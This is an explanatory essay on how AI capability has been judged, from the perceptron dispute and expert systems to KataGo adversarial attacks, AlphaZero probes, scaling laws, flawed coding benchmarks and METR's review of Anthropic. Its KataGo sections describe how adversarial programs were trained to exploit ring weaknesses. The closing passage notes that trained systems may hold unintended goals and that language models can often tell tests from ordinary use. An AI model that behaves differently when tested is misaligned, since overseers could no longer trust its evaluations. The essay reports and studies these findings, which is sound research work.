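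The case for language models is that they learn from text by a general method that keeps improving with more computation. By Sutton's four steps, that looks like the winning approach. The case against them rests on the 2019 essay's conclusion that programs should make discoveries instead of containing what people have discovered. AlphaGo Zero's results suggest that human examples can hold a system back.

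Go may be a poor guide here, because most uses of language have no rules that decide a winner. The two approaches have also partly merged. Developers train a model on human text, then let it practise on problems in mathematics and programming, where another program can check the results. In those areas, the quality of the text no longer sets a fixed limit on what the model can learn, although the model could hardly have begun without it.

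### Programs written by language models

Language models can also write explicit programs for playing games. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, the rules of a game in ordinary language and recordings of five games. The model wrote a Python program that listed the legal moves, calculated the effect of each move and checked whether the game had ended. A conventional tree search then used this program to choose moves, with 1,000 simulations per move.

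The first version of the program was often wrong, so the researchers turned every step of the recorded games into a test and sent any errors back to the model to correct. They repeated this until the program passed all the tests or the model reached its limit of calls. For card games, the model also had to write code that guessed the hidden cards from what a player had seen.

Across ten games, four of them invented for the study, the written program with search beat or matched Gemini choosing its own moves in nine. In the five games without hidden information, it also played about as well as the same search using the true code. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports the same advantage in Connect Four, where the program with search beat the model's own play 29–1. All the model calls in that study cost about $2.

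These results suggest that a language model's knowledge of a game was more useful as code for a search than for choosing moves directly. But the two players didn't have the same amount of computation, and models have improved greatly since Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) aims to make the approach work with much smaller models.

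The programs bring back some advantages of an expert system. A person can read the code, find the faulty line and change it. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) also lists speed and exact syntax as reasons to use code, but notes that code alone often fails to cover everything that can happen in an environment. Expert systems were brittle for the same reason. The program for one bargaining game passed every test from the recorded games but got 1.7% of new steps wrong.

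Gin rummy was the clearest failure. After 500 calls to the model, the program still got between a fifth and a quarter of the test steps wrong (the paper's figures disagree). Lehrach and colleagues suspect the cause was the game's scoring, which has several stages that depend on one another. The program still did at least as well as Gemini playing on its own, mainly because Gemini was so weak at the game. The model had the complete rules in writing but failed to turn them into a correct program, so the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck can't explain this failure.

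## Why did researchers reject neural networks, then adopt them?

AI researchers lost interest in neural networks in the 1960s and returned to them in the 1980s. Many neglected them again from the mid-1990s, then adopted them almost everywhere after 2012. Experimental results partly explain these shifts, but funding, hardware and the choice of tests also mattered.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

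The US Navy's research office paid for Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, and a press release in 1958 made it famous. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) uses publications and interviews with participants to reconstruct the dispute that followed. Marvin Minsky quarrelled with Rosenblatt at conferences, and in about 1963 he and Seymour Papert set out to establish what perceptrons could not do. Papert later acknowledged that one motive was to stop neural networks from using up research money. Their book, *Perceptrons*, came out in 1969.

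Minsky and Papert analysed a machine with a grid of input points, a layer of units that each received input from some of those points, and an output unit that computed a weighted sum. Training changed only the weights of that sum. They argued that the design was interesting only if each unit was connected to a small part of the grid, since otherwise a single unit could compute the answer by itself. They proved that some tasks cannot be done under this restriction. At least one unit must be connected to every point to tell whether the number of dark points is odd or even. Telling whether a figure is all in one piece on a grid of 100 × 100 points requires some units to be connected to many hundreds of them, and the number grows with the grid.

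A simplified proof covers units that each take input from only a small circle. It uses four long figures that differ only at their two ends, which are too far apart for any unit to cover both. The first figure is in two pieces. Changing either end joins the pieces, but changing both leaves two pieces again. If the machine outputs "connected" when its score is above 0, and the first figure scores −1, each change must add more than 1 to the score, say 2. Since no unit covers both ends, the effects of the two changes add, giving −1 + 2 + 2 = 3, and the machine wrongly outputs "connected". Other weights fail in the same way, for the same reason a single unit can't compute exclusive-or.

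An ordinary computer program can do this task easily. It finds a dark point, erases everything joined to it, and checks whether anything is left.

None of these proofs applied to networks with several trainable layers. Minsky and Papert gave only their "intuitive judgement" that the extension to such networks was "sterile", and they called testing that judgement an important research problem. Many readers nevertheless took the book to show that neural networks in general were a dead end.

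David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, objected in a 1970 review that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, so a model of human perception doesn't need to either. He also wrote that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for "the final structure". Bernard Widrow, who had led another early neural network project, told Olazaran that the theorems were "pretty much irrelevant" because his group had already moved on to more complicated networks.

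### Why the objections failed

By 1969 few people were left to press these objections. Widrow was applying his learning rule to antennas and telephone systems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had dropped neural networks for symbolic robotics when its funding ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt was still building Tobermory, a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak, but he never got the money for a large machine. Marvin Denicoff, a former Navy research official, recalled that his office had $40,000 or $50,000 to give, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA had chosen symbolic AI. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

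The decline began before the book appeared. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had already failed to attract more money well before 1969. Minsky's arguments had also been circulating since the late 1950s, so the book was not the only cause of the decline.

Olazaran concludes that a social process closed the debate, and that the superiority of symbolic AI was a result of that process, not its cause. The documents support a weaker claim. The theorems gave no reason to abandon networks with more layers, so money and influence probably helped turn a narrow result into a general verdict. But neural network researchers themselves admitted that they needed hidden units and had no good way to train them. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt through the Navy, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. A sponsor could reasonably have stopped paying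 without believing that Minsky and Papert had proved anything about larger networks.

Olazaran conducted his interviews in 1989, when neural networks were popular again and both sides had reasons to retell the story. In 1981 Minsky had said that *Perceptrons*, his 1969 book with Papert, "put a stop" to papers on perceptrons. By 1988 Papert was saying that AI had appropriated the book, and that more than half of it was about things perceptrons could do. Accounts of how much early work there had been also grew. The book mentions perhaps a hundred groups, but Minsky told Olazaran that there had been maybe thousands of projects.

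### What "AI" named

Later students learned from their textbooks that neural networks were not worth pursuing. The historian Thomas Haigh, writing in *Communications of the ACM*, found seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. Their eight authors all had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had done their doctorates under Minsky. The most widely used book, by Patrick Winston, never mentioned neural networks, although Winston specialised in machine learning and computer vision. Elaine Rich's textbook, published in 1983, three years before the *Nature* paper that popularised backpropagation, dismissed them in two sentences. Rich wrote that many people had tried to build learning programs from random networks but "none of them have met with any degree of success", so the book would not discuss them further.

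Rich's judgement was defensible for AI as the textbooks defined it, but it left out successes that went by other names. Widrow's learning rule came out of neural network research and did well in engineering under the name adaptive signal processing. According to Haigh, labels such as pattern recognition were used because AI had come to mean symbolic methods. Students who read only AI textbooks would probably not have known to look for work under these other names.

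John McCarthy later wrote that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and animals, which included early neural networks. *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) quotes this remark and traces how the labels were used in later decades. In the 1980s, the researchers who revived neural networks called their work "parallel distributed processing" because the older name, "connectionism", had a bad reputation. After expert systems stalled, "artificial intelligence" became an embarrassment too, and by the early 1990s researchers had almost stopped using the term. It came back in the 2010s as a name for neural networks.

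The reversal was less dramatic than it looks. Most of the researchers who lost to AlexNet in 2012 already used trained classifiers and had dismissed neural networks for their own reasons. They were not symbolic AI researchers who had once dismissed the perceptron.

### Two camps in the citations

Cardon and colleagues also tried to measure the split. Their study, published in English as *Neurons spike back*, used records from Web of Science, a database of academic publications, as of February 2018. They first collected 27,656 publications that mentioned "artificial intelligence" and mapped the 100 authors these cited most, linking those who were often cited together. A program that looks for closely linked groups divided the map in two, with Hinton, LeCun and David Rumelhart in one group and McCarthy, Minsky, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell in the other.

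The map shows whose work people discuss together, not who agreed with whom. It places Hubert Dreyfus among the symbolic researchers he spent decades criticising. It also places Vladimir Vapnik, a creator of the support vector machine, in the same group as Hinton and LeCun, although support vector machines had displaced neural networks in the 1990s. The two groups therefore correspond roughly to learning from data and writing knowledge by hand, not to neural networks and everything else.

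For a second chart, Cardon and colleagues used search terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning" to find 106,278 connectionist publications, and terms such as "expert system", "Lisp" and "minimax" to find 65,522 symbolic ones. They then compared how many works each collection cited from each period between 1935 and 2005. The connectionist collection cited more works from the early years, the symbolic collection cited more from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and the connectionist collection again cited more from the mid-1990s onward.

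That last date is puzzling, because the same study describes 1995 to 2007 as years in which neural network researchers could hardly get support. The chart probably dates the cited works, not the citations. A paper from 1997 that everyone ignored until 2015 would still count towards the 1990s. If so, the chart shows which old work later proved useful, but it is weak evidence of what researchers thought at the time.

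### Before and after AlexNet

Cardon and colleagues relied on interviews with three French computer scientists to describe opinions at the time. One, who worked in computer vision, said that until 2010 a paper on neural networks had almost no chance of being accepted. The researcher also said that when LeCun was a visiting professor at their laboratory, nobody wanted to have lunch with him.

Another researcher remembered that advocates of support vector machines kept objecting for years that neural network training was not convex, so it might stop short of the best weights. In 2007, after the main machine learning conference rejected the neural network group's papers, the group held its own session and took people there by bus. In his talk, LeCun asked who was afraid of non-convex functions and argued that if a method works without a theoretical guarantee, the theory is inadequate.

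The sceptics had reasons beyond prejudice. According to the vision researcher, LeCun's ten-layer network did no better than its rivals. LeCun blamed a shortage of data and turned out to be right, but a reviewer in 2007 had no way to know that.

The same researcher described the October 2012 conference where Alex Krizhevsky presented AlexNet to a packed room. The leading vision researchers were stunned because AlexNet dispensed with ten years of careful work on features. Someone asked whether the network could cope if the image shifted. Krizhevsky didn't understand the question, and LeCun answered it from the back of the room. When Fei-Fei Li, who had led the creation of ImageNet, asked LeCun whether these networks were fundamentally different from his own of the 1980s, he said they were exactly the same.

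The story was told more than five years later, and some of it is exaggerated. The researcher said the network had 100 million parameters, when it had about 61 million, and LeCun's answer, if he gave it, left out rectified units and dropout. But the unease sounds genuine. People in the field wanted to understand why each step of a method worked, and they couldn't learn that from a lower error rate. They switched to neural networks anyway, most of them within a year or two.

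Speech researchers had adopted neural networks first. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh, Hinton recalls that Google was already using them for speech recognition in Android by 2012, and calls AlexNet "kind of the way the dam broke".

### Results, hardware, tests and companies

The simplest explanation of the change after 2012 is that neural networks won on tests their opponents had already accepted. Hand-made features had won the first two ImageNet contests, so nobody could say that the organisers had designed the contest for neural networks, and anyone who doubted the result could train a network and check. The two sides in the perceptron dispute had no such test, and could not even agree on whether a machine ought to recognise connected figures. This explanation doesn't account for why neural networks took so long to produce better results.

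In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks had to wait for programmable graphics cards, which can do many simple calculations at once.

In the 1960s, Rosenblatt's Mark I perceptron stored its weights in potentiometers (adjustable resistors) that electric motors turned during training. Symbolic programs, by contrast, ran on digital computers, which kept improving independently of AI research. A few laboratories also controlled much of the access to these computers. According to Cardon and colleagues, the circle around MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of what ARPA and the US Air Force spent on AI research between 1964 and 1974.

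Hooker argues that research ideas succeed partly because they suit the available hardware. This better explains why an approach was delayed than why it succeeded. In the 1980s companies built computers especially for Lisp, a language widely used in symbolic AI, but symbolic AI still stalled. In 2011 a team in the ImageNet contest ran hand-made features on a graphics card, and its error rate was much higher than AlexNet's a year later.

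In *Value-Laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2020), Ravit Dotan and Smitha Milli argue that the rise of a method changes how researchers compare methods, which then helps it rise further. As deep learning spread, researchers increasingly ran comparisons with plentiful data and computing power, the conditions that suit deep learning best. They add that this choice carries social values, because it favours organisations that can afford the computers and hold the data.

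In 2012, AlexNet won the kind of contest that supplies 1.2 million labelled photographs and allows a week of training. A support vector machine might well have won one that supplied 200 photographs and allowed an hour on a laptop. Which contest matters depends on the use. A company with millions of users has plentiful data, while a hospital studying a rare disease doesn't. So Dotan and Milli are right that the choice of test was not neutral, though AlexNet's advantage on large collections is real. A neural network might win the second contest now, since developers can take one trained on a huge collection and adapt it with a few examples.

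Research moved into companies mostly too late to explain the first wave of adoption. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016) lists purchases of AI companies by Facebook, Twitter, Intel and others, and puts the price Google paid for DeepMind in 2014 at $400–600 million. Spending on that scale followed the results of 2012, and probably had more effect on how far neural networks spread afterwards, including to problems that didn't need them. One of the 12 researchers Work interviewed compared their popularity to finding a hammer in a toolbox "and then hitting everything with it". The interviewees had recommended one another, so their views may not be typical.

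Companies had helped less directly before 2012. AT&T employed LeCun, and Google and Microsoft had recordings and computers that few universities could match. Cardon and colleagues argue that contact with such companies gave neural network researchers a new standard to appeal to. They could point to how well a program predicted real data instead of debating convexity.

### What expert-system builders made of AlphaGo

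In May 2018 a group of people who had built and sold expert systems in the 1980s met to discuss what had happened since. The Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) is the transcript of their session on machine learning. They agreed that AlphaGo was important but disagreed about why.

Brad Allen, of the expert-system company Inference, thought deep learning had given DeepMind a faster and simpler way to acquire the kind of knowledge people had put into chess programs by hand. Peter Friedland, of Intellicorp, called AlphaGo "a victory for knowledge combined with machine learning". Paul Harmon, who had published a newsletter on expert systems, was most impressed that AlphaGo played moves Go masters had considered and rejected, and that masters then adopted them. Friedland attributed the new moves partly to the program's ability to look further ahead than a person can.

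Friedland's description fits the 2016 version of AlphaGo much better than AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. DeepMind had announced AlphaGo Zero seven months before the meeting.

The moderator asked whether such methods could have produced the rules of expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s, without all the interviews. Edward Feigenbaum, who had promoted those systems more than anyone, said he didn't know, because nobody had a proper theory of why networks with many layers work. Reid Smith, who had worked on expert systems at the oil-services company Schlumberger, said he had never had nearly enough labelled examples. Feigenbaum agreed that the data had not existed. One of his medical programs had used about 400 rules and 215 cases, and each case came with a doctor's explanation. In those days, he said, "we wanted a gold bar; we didn't want gold dust". A learning program could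 use the dust, meaning individual examples, but it needed 100,000 of them and far more computing power than anyone had then.

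## How does the shift change the way capability is judged?

People can read an expert system's rules, so a physician could check whether MYCIN could identify *Bacteroides* by looking for rules with that conclusion. Reading AlexNet's 61 million weights wouldn't show whether the network can recognise a hearse. The practical way to find out is to test it on photographs of hearses.

The contrast between reading rules and testing models is real but easy to exaggerate. Reading a rule shows what it does alone, but nobody could predict from the text how XCON's thousands of rules would behave together, so builders of expert systems also ran test cases, such as R1's 50 orders and MYCIN's ten patients. Reading also doesn't show whether a rule is right. The pathologists' soybean rules looked sensible, but only a test showed how often they ranked the wrong disease first. Some learned models, such as small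 decision trees, are as readable as any rule base.

Reading a program's rules and tables is a better way to establish what it can't do than testing it. If none of them mentions a drug, the program can't recommend that drug. A learned model that fails a test may still succeed with more search, a differently worded question or a little more training. The same AlphaGo Zero network, for example, was over 2,000 Elo points stronger with search than without.

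One failure in a reliability test proves that a program has a weakness, but many successes can't prove that it has none. If a program handles 300 randomly chosen cases without a mistake, its true error rate could still be 1%, because a program with that error rate would get through all 300 about 5% of the time. This estimate holds only for cases like the ones tested.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

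KataGo, released in 2019, is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions, and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights.

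The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a hand-written rule to KataGo against premature passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They trained another adversary against the repaired program, and it found a deeper weakness. It led KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often changed its estimate only one move before it lost the ring. The attack also worked without the passing rule:

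| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. The last row covers only 50 games, so the true win rate could be from about 58% to 84%, but more search clearly didn't remove the weakness.

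The adversary otherwise plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. Elo ratings can't represent this, because they rate anyone who beats a strong player as strong. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo would, by itself, give it a rating over 600 points higher than KataGo's.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the trick against KataGo and four other strong programs. They adapted it to new opponents better than the adversary did. The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two of those four programs.

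As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness in KataGo during three years of public use. Ordinary games are an inefficient way to find such a flaw. If it mattered in one normal game in a million, 10,000 test games would have about a 1% chance of including such a game. The adversary found the flaw because its training rewarded any play that beat KataGo.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

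In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. The existing adversary soon stopped winning, but began winning again after further training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions and tried two other defences. For one, they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The first row below comes from the earlier study.

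| Defended program | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring round a small group | 65,536 | 42% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in a line of play that relies on capturing one back. A rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture, and a group that KataGo had evaluated as dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though it was trained under that rule and its input marked the moves the rule forbids.

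After nine rounds, the defended program could beat every attacker from earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's compute, won 81% of its games. The rings look much alike to a person, and a beginner can learn to defend against them from a short explanation, whereas the program seems to have learned about particular rings.

Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, but ring attacks still beat it, so convolution is not the cause of the weakness. They suspect self-play, because a program that only plays itself may never have to correct a faulty way of judging groups.

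The defences did make attacks harder, particularly when KataGo searched deeply. The remaining weakness hardly matters to someone who uses KataGo to review their own games, but it would matter a great deal to someone who bet on the program against opponents free to look for weaknesses.

Inspecting the network helped a little once the flaw was known. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The network's outputs were similar up to layer 25, but a few groups of units in layer 26 responded very differently. The comparison showed where in the network to look but didn't show how to repair the program.

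### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so its network might have judged positions in ways that no player would recognise. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested this with probes. A probe is a weighted sum of the outputs of one layer's units, fitted to predict a chess concept such as king safety. If such a simple formula predicts the concept in new positions, the layer must contain information about it.

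Many of the concepts came from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, the version AlphaZero had beaten. The researchers programmed another 116, such as whether a player can capture the opposing queen. They fitted a separate probe for each concept, layer and stage of training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games, and tested it on other positions. A penalty on the weights made each probe use only a small share of the layer's 16,384 outputs.

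For concepts with a numerical value, the score was

r<sup>2</sup> = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

Suppose four positions have mobility values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the probe predicts 1.5, 2, 3 and 3.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5, and the squared differences between the actual values and their average of 2.5 add up to 5, so r<sup>2</sup> is 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9. A probe that always predicted the average would score 0.

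After 64,000 training steps, the probes of the tenth and later layers predicted Stockfish's total score with an r<sup>2</sup> above 0.75. Many concepts began to appear at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results. Early in training, the network's estimate of who would win depended mostly on material (the pieces each side has left), while king safety and mobility became important later. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead even without search.

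Some concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard or impossible to predict. A low score might mean that the network lacks the concept or that it represents it in a form too complicated for the probe. A high score is also ambiguous, because the probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies the concept, and the network may not use the information at all.

Some of the probe's mistakes were informative. In the 12 positions where the probe most overrated White compared with Stockfish's formula, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish could leave such captures to its search, so its formula didn't have to account for them.

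Probes require people to list the concepts in advance, so they can show whether a network has learned king safety but cannot reveal an idea that no player has thought of.

### Teaching new ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas that players didn't already have:

1. They collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves.
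2. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. They looked for a weighted sum of a layer's outputs that stayed higher along the chosen line (or lower, if the plan was to prevent something). Each such sum was a candidate concept.
3. They trained an earlier version of the network on examples of each concept and tested it on others. They kept only concepts that this version didn't already know and could learn, which removed 97.6% of them.
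4. They removed another 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not represent them better than human games did.

Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these counts:

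| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn advance, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn advance weakened Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever".

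Together, the players gave 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lessons and 24 afterwards. The study had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so practice or easier puzzles may explain part of the gain. On one concept, a player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed the move in a new puzzle afterwards. The results suggest that strong players can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but are too few to show how much they can learn.

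The grandmasters learned from examples, so nobody had to state the concepts in words. Shapiro thought a struggling expert could train an apprentice in much the same way, but here a program supplied the examples.

### Hofstadter's prediction about chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He suggested that a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and recalls finding it far-fetched even at the time. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997.

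The prediction was based on an inference that works fairly well for people. Someone who plays chess superbly must have a good memory and be able to concentrate and plan, and can use these abilities elsewhere. Deep Blue reached the same results with fast chips and a formula specific to chess. The inference still fails for machines in 2026. Language models can discuss poetry at length, but the strongest chess programs only play chess.

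Hofstadter later dismissed Deep Blue's success as giving no insight into intelligence. His view is consistent with the machine's design, but it implies that he had been wrong to treat winning at chess as a test of general intelligence.

### What scaling laws can forecast

Developers want to know what a larger model will be able to do before they pay to train it. They can forecast one quantity quite well, the loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. For each piece of text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gave the right piece a probability of 25%, the loss is 1.39, and at 50% it is 0.69.

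In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the average loss falls smoothly as models, training data and compute grow. Researchers at DeepMind revised the formulas in 2022. A simple scaling law has the form

loss = E + A × C<sup>−α</sup>

The formula for the loss is E + A/C^α, where C is the training compute and E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. Researchers fit E, A and α to small models and then extend the curve to larger ones. Suppose E is 1.7, A is 1 and α is 0.15, with C measured in multiples of a small training run. The loss is 2.70 for the small run, 2.41 with ten times the compute and 2.20 with a hundred times. The formula predicts 2.05 for a run a thousand times as large.

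You can't tell from a forecast loss of 2.05 which tasks the model will be able to do, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. If answers to sums make up one piece in a thousand, a model that cuts its loss on them from 3 to 0.1 lowers its average loss by only 0.003. A slight improvement on common words could lower the average by the same amount, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in arithmetic.

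Many tasks also require a whole chain of correct steps. If a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, smooth improvement at each step can look like a sudden jump:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that many apparent jumps in language models' abilities came from all-or-nothing scoring. Giving partial credit makes progress look smoother and easier to forecast. But users often need the whole task done, and forecasters may not know in advance which steps the task involves.

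Better prediction doesn't always mean better performance, as with Tesauro's expert-trained backgammon networks. A scaling law for the text-prediction stage of a language model's training doesn't cover the further training that models now go through afterwards, or the varying amount of computation they can use on each answer.

### How a benchmark wore out

Developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which can become less useful as models improve. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and must change the code to fix it without seeing the tests used to check the result. Three software engineers reviewed each candidate problem to remove unfair ones.

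OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had serious flaws. One set of tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for features that the problem descriptions did not specify.

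If those 82 problems were impossible to solve fairly, the highest fair score would be about 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. The true limit could be higher, because some of the flawed problems were extremely difficult rather than impossible, or lower, because the audit covered only 138 of the 500 problems. Either way, a difference of a few points between leading models no longer showed much about which was more capable.

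The answers had also leaked into training data. The problems came from public projects whose code many model developers train on. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or their fixes from memory. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given little more than its ID number.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels the older test "Flawed".

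Even a fair score would measure only a narrow skill. Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, found that SWE-bench Verified consists mainly of simple bug fixes in familiar projects. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of those projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests, and they would have rejected many of them. An employer who took a high score as proof of good all-round programming would repeat Hofstadter's inference on a smaller scale.

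In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish the results of audits and checks for leaked answers, along with a second score on any cleaned-up subset. This would make scores easier to trust, though it wouldn't make them cover more skills.

### Combining benchmarks and looking inside a company

The Epoch Capabilities Index places many benchmarks on one scale, so that models can still be compared when some benchmarks become too easy. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and a model's expected score depends on the gap between the two. In a simplified version, a model one unit above a benchmark's difficulty scores 73%, a model five units above scores 99.3%, and a model six units above scores 99.8%, so the benchmark barely separates the two strongest models. Harder benchmarks can separate them, and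 models tested on both easy and hard benchmarks make it possible to place both kinds on the same scale. But a single number can hide uneven abilities, and flaws in the underlying benchmarks still affect it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used an internal version of this index, along with other evidence from inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing and staff. METR estimated that progress on the company's index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

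Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. To explain the difference, METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The public can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

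People with access to the same evidence can still disagree about it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

Forecasts add more uncertainty. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, possibly less than a year away. That assumes that the trend continues and that gains on well-specified tasks carry over to the rest of research. Both assumptions may prove true, but the index can't establish either. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that the relevant capabilities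 are also getting harder to measure.

### Is testing enough?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that his co-founder Chris Olah likes to say AI systems are grown more than built. Developers choose a network's layout, data and training procedure, but not what each weight will do. In a book published the same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went further, arguing that training can produce goals nobody intended and that good behaviour in tests gives no assurance about how a far more powerful system would behave. The rings that beat KataGo show that years of excellent results can coexist with a serious flaw, though they don't show that a program has hidden goals.

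However, people rely on many things they only partly understand. Doctors prescribed some drugs for decades before anyone knew how they worked, because trials had shown they were effective. Banks could use learned cheque readers without knowing what each weight did, since they could measure the error rate and have people check uncertain cases. Interpretability can add to such tests without explaining the whole network, as the chess studies show.

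Testing is enough for uses like cheque reading, because tomorrow's cheques will look much like today's and a bank can correct a misread amount. The case for relying on tests is weaker for a general-purpose model, because people put it to new uses every day and some deliberately look for weaknesses. The comparison with drugs is also limited, because a drug can't respond to being in a trial, whereas researchers have found that language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use.
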